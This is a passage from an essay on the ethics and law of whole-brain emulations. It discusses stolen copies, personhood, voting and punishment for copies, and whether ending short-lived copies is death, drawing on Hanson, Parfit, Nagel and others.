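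In later surveys, from 2021 and 2023, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) asked 3,500 American adults about more capable machines. In 2023, about one in five thought some AI was already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, which is far more sympathy than people show for game characters. But 69% wanted to ban sentient AI. *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI* uses answers from 2,401 participants in the same survey, who predicted whether humans would exploit AI labour, treat AI cruelly or protect its welfare. Their expectations were mixed on average, and their views of AI's mental abilities helped to predict their answers to every question.

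In "Subjective Experience in AI Systems" (2025), Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 838 members of the American public and 582 AI researchers. In both groups, more people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of AI systems that had experiences. But support was much weaker than it was for protecting animals, roughly as Caplan predicted.

Research on attitudes to uploading mostly concerns the procedure. In 2018, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues published four studies with a total of 952 participants. People who were easily disgusted by sexual matters or who valued purity tended to condemn uploading, and science-fiction fans tended to approve of it. This suggests that some people would recoil from emulations for reasons unrelated to whether emulations can suffer.

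Caplan is right to distrust what people tell pollsters, but experiments on behaviour don't fully support him. In 2018, Aike Horstmann and colleagues asked participants to switch off a small robot after working with it. The robot begged 43 of them to leave it on, and 13 of those refused to switch it off. In a harsher test that Mel Slater and colleagues reported in 2006, participants gave electric shocks to a virtual woman who protested. Those who could see and hear her became distressed even though they knew she wasn't real, yet most of them gave every shock the experimenter asked for. People evidently feel for machines that plead with them, but many will still hurt those machines when someone in charge expects it.

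The first emulations would have a great advantage over these machines because they would have names, careers and living relatives. If an emulation remembers its mother, she is unlikely to think of it as a game character. This advantage would protect a famous first volunteer much better than the millionth copy in a data centre that no human visits.

### Stolen copies

An emulation living among kind people under excellent laws could still become a slave if somebody stole a copy of it. Hanson warned in his Extropy essay that one stolen copy might become millions, "tortured into working as slaves in various hidden corners". The torture would leave no marks on a body, and the original might never learn of the theft.

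Competition between employers helps workers because they can move to a better one, but a stolen copy can't leave. A thief would have some of the same costs as a legal employer, so low wages would limit the profit from ordinary work. But the thief wouldn't have to pay for training. If a lawyer's fee includes $2,000 a year to repay an investor who funded her education, whoever steals a copy of her keeps that $2,000, much as software pirates avoid the cost of writing a program. Thieves would also have other reasons to steal copies, such as obtaining their passwords or their employers' secrets, or taking revenge.

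The risk of theft grows with the size of the clan. Suppose thieves steal one copy in every million each year. Someone who exists only once could ignore that risk. A clan of a million copies would have about a 63% chance of at least one theft, and a clan of a billion would suffer about a thousand. Each theft would expose memories that most of the clan shared.

In 1994 Hanson suggested that emulations might keep to physical bodies whose skulls would destroy their contents if broken into, and travel as data only with strong encryption. *The Age of Em* adds operating systems with cores mathematically proven secure, and designs that give each program only the powers it needs. Caplan doubted that computers could be so secure. A proof can rule out certain programming errors, but someone could still bribe a technician. Emulations could reduce that risk by dividing the key to each backup among several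 companies, so that no single employee could unlock it.

A clan's members could also agree in advance never to work for a thief, which would make them less useful to steal. But the thief could restart a copy from the same saved moment until some threat worked, or imitate its usual office so convincingly that it kept working willingly, unaware it had been stolen. Governments could search for the hardware, since running a million slaves would take a lot of electricity, but a thief with only one victim could hide the hardware in a cupboard.

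### Legal standing today

No country has a law on emulated people. Under existing law in most countries, if scanning destroyed someone's brain, that person would be legally dead. Their property would go to their heirs, and the emulation would legally be a file on somebody's computer. If a thief copied the file, the law would treat its owner as the victim.

The Thirteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution, which abolished slavery, doesn't specify who can be a slave. In 2012 a federal court in California dismissed a lawsuit that tried to use it to free five killer whales from SeaWorld, ruling that the amendment applies only to persons. An emulation would have a better case than a whale, since it could testify that it was a person and remembered living as a human. But Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to artificial intelligence. Courts there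 would have to decide whether a copy of a human brain counts as artificial intelligence under those laws.

Under existing law, a person planning a scan could leave their money to a trust or company with instructions to run the emulation and consult it about its affairs. The human managers would keep the legal power, though, so the emulation would depend on their honesty.

Personhood would give emulations the right to quit, but that right is worth little to an emulation that can't pay for hardware. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state law that effectively made it a crime to leave a job without repaying an advance. A human who quits in debt can usually find food and shelter, while an emulation that misses its payments may stop running. An emulation could live more cheaply by running slower. If it costs $10,000 a year at human speed and cost is proportional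 to speed, it costs $10 a year at a thousandth of that speed, apart from storage. A law that guaranteed every emulation this minimum would let it quit any job and wait for a better offer, though each day it experienced while waiting would take 2.7 years of real time.

### Votes, debts and punishment

Giving every emulation an equal vote would invite abuse. If new copies could vote at once, a candidate who was behind by 50,000 votes could win by having a supporter copied 50,001 times the night before the election. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed, so that an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would have a thousand times the vote of one at human speed. A candidate with a fixed budget would then gain nothing by copying, because a thousand emulations at human speed would cost the same and have the same total vote as the fast one. But votes would also be proportional to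 spending on hardware, so the rich could buy elections openly and slow retirees would have almost no say.

Giving each clan a single vote, as in the scheme that treats a clan as one legal unit, would avoid both problems. It would also give a clan of a billion workers no more voting power than one biological human. A milder rule would make new copies wait before they could vote. The wait would have to be measured in clock time, because fast emulations could live through a subjective year in nine hours.

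Debts are easier, because the law already deals with people who borrow together. Suppose Ben borrows $30,000, then makes ten copies. If only one of them owed the money, the group could keep all its assets with the others and leave the lender with nothing. If each owed the full sum separately, the lender could collect $330,000. Courts could treat Ben and his copies as joint borrowers, so the lender could pursue any of them until it had its $30,000 back. The same rule would be unfair for debts that one copy ran up after the split, unless the clan had agreed to guarantee its members' debts.

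In Extropy, Hanson asked which copies a court should punish for a crime. It matters whether the crime happened before or after the copying. If Dan embezzles money on Monday and splits into a hundred copies on Tuesday, all of them remember doing it. Sentencing each copy to five years in prison would total 500 years for one theft, but punishing only one would leave 99 thieves unpunished. If one copy embezzles on Wednesday, the others have done nothing wrong, though they might have done the same in its place.

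An emulation running at a thousand times human speed could serve a prison sentence of five subjective years in less than two days of clock time. That may be enough if the purpose is to make the criminal suffer or reflect, but it would do little to protect the public. A court might have to set one term in subjective time and another in clock time, and slow the prisoner down so that both end together.

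A clan could make a short-lived copy to commit a fraud, keep the proceeds, and let the copy end before anyone noticed. No court could then punish the culprit, so the only deterrent would be the shared liability that Hanson expects clans to accept. For most crimes, fining the clan more than the proceeds would be enough, and no innocent copy would have to go to prison.

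## Is ending a short-lived copy a death?

Most short-lived copies would do legitimate work. Hanson expects workers to make them at the start of the day, often for tasks of about a subjective hour, and to retire or end them before the day is over. He estimates that this would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever the copies learned would be lost.

Short-lived copies seem to save money because they don't need time to rest. If Cora, the contract lawyer, costs $10,000 a year to run, each subjective hour costs $1.14. If she works 12 hours a day and rests for the other 12, an hour of her work costs $2.28. At eight hours of work a day, it costs $3.42. A copy that starts rested and ends after an hour of work costs $1.14. Ending the copy also loses what it learned. This matters little for a lawyer with fifty years' experience, but a trainee's copies could all make the same mistake, and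 the trainee would not remember it. The copies could leave notes, though notes are a poor way to pass on a skill.

The forgetting would be useful for some jobs. A police officer's copy could search someone's private files, report only whether it had found a crime, and end. Hanson also imagines two negotiators who each put a copy into a sealed "safe". One copy tells the other a secret, and the safe reveals only whether the listener now agrees.

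Retiring a copy instead of ending it would often cost too much. Slowing a copy down doesn't make its subjective time any cheaper, so an hour of retirement costs as much as an hour of work. Giving a copy one hour of retirement for its hour of work would therefore cancel the saving over a Cora who works 12 hours a day. High returns on savings could change this. If the economy doubled every month and investments grew as fast, an operator could pause the copy, invest $1.14, and have enough for six weeks of retirement after ten months. Without such returns, employers would usually prefer to end the copies.

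### Forgetting or killing

Hanson expects emulations to see a short-lived copy as "a part of them they choose not to remember". His essay "Is Forgotten Party Death?" compares ending the copy to forgetting a party. Someone who knows they won't remember tonight's party doesn't usually think they will die when it ends. Slate Star Codex points out that Hanson's forecast hardly depends on whether this view is correct, because the emulations who believe it will be the ones who volunteer to be copied.

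In another comparison, quoted in Reason, Hanson likens emulated copies to software. Erasing the last copy of a valuable program may be an enormous loss, but erasing one of many is a minor one, so deleting an emulated copy made a few hours ago would usually be "a rather small loss". That is true for the program's owner, but it doesn't show that the loss is small for the copy, which, unlike ordinary software, may have wanted to go on. Reason's reviewer objects that each copy would be fully aware and have its own identity, so it might resist, though it would have little time or computing power to do so.

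Hanson is less sure than these remarks suggest. In an interview with Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he said he had "really struggled with" how emulations would feel about their own copies, because no present relationship is much like theirs.

*Superintelligence 18* summarises Bostrom's concern that people will often find it convenient to make a copy and later turn it off, "in a sense killing a person". If a million workers each made five short-lived copies a day, and ending each copy was a death, five million people would die each day, about thirty times as many as die now.

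Sandberg leaves the matter more open. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he asks in his paper whether an emulated being is really dead if identical copies exist, and whether people who kept deleting copies would be respecting its dignity. If his comparison of emulations with biological patients rules out switching off a brain-damaged emulation, it seems to rule out ending a healthy copy too. But the analogy is weakest for short-lived copies, because no biological patient has a duplicate who will go home to the same family that evening.

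### Five copies of Cora

Suppose Cora makes five copies of herself at nine o'clock. Each reviews one contract, and at ten the operator ends all five. Cora, who spent the hour talking to a client, carries on.

On one view, nobody has died. The philosopher Mark Walker argues in "Personal Identity and Uploading" (2011) that the type matters to a person's identity as well as the particular instance, so a person can survive the loss of one instance as a novel survives the loss of one printed book. Cora survives as a type because an instance of her is still running, but she has lost five hours of memories, along with anything the copies learned or decided.

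Derek Parfit came close to the same practical conclusion without claiming that the copies are one person. In his best-known case, quoted in Velleman's *Persons in Prospect* (2015), a machine scans Parfit on Earth and builds a replica of him on Mars, but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. The replica promises to love his wife, care for his children and finish his book. Parfit held that this is about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters is that someone continues his memories, intentions and character, though he admitted that this was hard to believe. He thought that ten minutes or ten days apart would make little difference, but that after forty years the replica would have lived a life of its own, and dying would be much worse. By this standard, Cora's hour-old copies would lose little, but a copy that had worked separately for decades would lose a great deal.

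Velleman thinks Parfit is wrong even about the first few days. When he remembers his grandfather taking him to the Empire State Building, he doesn't have to work out which child in the memory was him, because the memory is a trace of that child's experience. He argues that this kind of link is what matters in survival, and that it depends on information passing from one mind to the other. Once Parfit and his replica separate, neither can inherit the other's experiences, however alike they are. Similarly, Cora will never remember anything that a copy of her sees at half past nine.

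This objection explains well why the promise of a surviving double might not console anyone, and it suggests a remedy. One participant in *Superintelligence 18* proposed merging a copy's memories into another copy instead of deleting them, but didn't know whether this was feasible. If it was, Cora would remember all five contracts, and it would be hard to say that anyone had died. But merging would require engineers to edit memories in a brain that Hanson assumes they barely understand.

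Other philosophers would count five deaths. Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that a person, like other physical things, follows one continuous path through space, so a duplicate that appears somewhere else is a new person. Each copy would be a person who lived for an hour with forty years of someone else's memories. David Lewis held in "Survival and Identity" (1976) that if one person seems to split into two, there were two people all along, who shared everything up to the split. On his view, Cora and her copies would be six people with a common past, and five of them would die at ten o'clock aged forty.

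Counting the deaths doesn't settle how bad they are. In "Death" (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that death harms people by taking away the good things that further life would have brought them. On this view, the harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. The table gives welfare per subjective year.

| If the operator had not ended the copies | Loss from ending all five |
|---|---|
| Each would have lived 20 more years at a welfare of 2 | 200 |
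| Each would have lived 20 more years at a welfare of −1 | −100, so ending them spares them harm |
| Nobody would have paid to run them for another minute | 0 |

The last row seems to let an employer make every ending harmless by refusing in advance to pay for anything longer. Nagel would probably reject this, since he thought even an unavoidable death might be bad for the person who dies. It is more sensible to compare the copy's hour with the life it could have had if someone had paid, though the saving on hardware is often the only reason the copy exists.

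A copy's young age is no reason to treat its death as a smaller loss. Jeff McMahan argues in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that death is worse for someone with strong mental ties to their own future, so he thinks a newborn loses less by dying than a young adult does. An hour-old copy of Cora has an adult's plans and attachments, so on this account its death is as bad as an adult's.

Some of those plans will succeed without the copy, though. If a copy wants its children to grow up safely, Cora will see to that, but nobody can watch them grow up on its behalf. Preference theorists therefore have a reason to think a copy loses less by dying than other people do, while hedonists count only the pleasure it would have had.

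On the total view, ending the copies may not make things worse. If the operator uses the same hardware to start five new copies at ten o'clock, the number of hours lived stays the same, and total welfare changes only if the new copies' hours are better or worse than the old copies' next hours would have been. People who find this monstrous probably think that killing someone wrongs them in a way that creating someone else cannot make up for.

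### What memory-blocking drugs suggest

Karnofsky sketches a conversation in which an original tries to comfort its short-lived copy by comparing the copy's end to falling asleep. The original says that someone will wake tomorrow with the same mind and the same friends, lacking only one day's memories. But the copy is worried about losing those memories, and ordinary sleepers keep theirs. Patients who take a memory-blocking drug are a closer comparison.

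Doctors often give the sedative midazolam before procedures such as colonoscopies. Many patients stay awake enough to talk and follow instructions, then remember little or nothing afterwards. Few seem to regard the missing half-hour as a death, either when they agree to the drug or when they go home. This supports Hanson, since it shows that people can calmly accept that they will completely forget an experience.

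The comparison between deleting a copy and midazolam amnesia is weaker than it looks. Midazolam reduces anxiety as well as memory, so a patient's calm during the procedure is little evidence of how an undrugged copy would feel. The patient also expects to go home afterwards, and does. The forgotten period can still affect the patient later. Michael Polster and colleagues reported in 1993 that midazolam impaired people's deliberate recall but largely spared priming, the unnoticed effect of having encountered something before. When an operator deletes a copy, only its finished work carries over, and the copy loses everything it would have gone on to experience as well as its memories.

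The comparison also doesn't justify making a copy suffer. Parfit imagined a patient who wakes in hospital, unable to remember whether he had a long and painful operation yesterday or is about to have a shorter one today. The patient hopes it was yesterday, even though he knows he will forget today's pain too. People evidently care about pain they won't remember. If Cora's copies are miserable while they work, their five hours of misery count in full, whether or not ending them is a death.

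### Fear of the end

Ending a copy could be bad for it even if it felt no fear, just as death can be bad for someone who dies asleep. A copy could also fear an ending that would not harm it. Epicurus argued that death harms nobody, because once it comes there is nobody left to harm, but a copy that accepted this argument might still be terrified.

Fear of the end would matter more in a short life than in a long one. A one-hour copy that dreads the end for its last ten minutes spends a sixth of its life afraid. A person who dreads death for the last week of an eighty-year life spends about one part in four thousand afraid. Since short-lived copies would do most of the work, ten minutes of dread in each could outweigh much of the pleasure in an emulation economy.

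Employers would have a reason to prevent this fear, since a frightened copy of a lawyer would make more mistakes when reading contracts. They could choose calm people to copy, or promise the copy a good evening before it is ended, as Karnofsky's original does by booking dinner with the copy's favourite people. They could also hide from the copy that it was a copy, which would spare it the fear but deny it any chance to object.

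### Whose consent should count?

In Extropy, Hanson compared an emulation deciding whether to make a copy with a parent deciding whether to have a child. But parents may not choose the day their child dies. Hanson later added the stricter condition that an emulation should be willing to take on any of the roles the copying creates. To meet it, Cora would have to accept that five of the six minds who remember pressing the button will end within the hour.

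Cora's experience could mislead her about what she is agreeing to. If she makes five copies on each of 250 working days, 1,250 copies end, but she remembers only 250 mornings on which she turned out to be the one who continued. Every new copy inherits the same reassuring memories, so each could be as surprised as the copy in Karnofsky's sketch, who protests that it wanted to make a copy, not to be one. Reading what earlier copies wrote in their last minutes would give her a fairer idea.

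Cora's consent is also least useful when the copies most need protection. If they are all Cora, she is only giving up some of her own memories and hardly needs anyone's permission, but if they are separate people, she is agreeing to other people's deaths. Participants in *Superintelligence 18* noted that the easiest people to recruit might be egoists who don't identify with their copies, and who would agree because they expected the harm to fall on someone else.

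A copy's answer at the end of the hour should count for more than Cora's answer at the start, even if her promise is also the copy's because it shares her past and remembers making the promise. Even within a single life, a patient who has signed a consent form can still refuse the operation, and the larger the stakes, the more people want that right. But the copy's answer would be good evidence only if refusing made a difference. In Karnofsky's sketch, the copy first learns that if it refuses to work, it will lose the dinner and end that night anyway. The original later offers it slow retirement, or a normal life as an identical twin, on condition that neither of them makes a short-lived copy again.

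A real choice would be expensive, because twenty subjective years for a copy that changed its mind would cost $200,000, against a saving of $1.14 on its hour of work. If more than about one copy in 175,000 took the offer, short-lived copies would cost more than a Cora who worked 12 hours a day. Pausing the copies that changed their minds would be much cheaper, and they could still be run later. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has asked whether emulations might have a right to run in real time. A paused copy would need at least a right to run eventually, because a permanent pause takes away as much of its future as deletion does.
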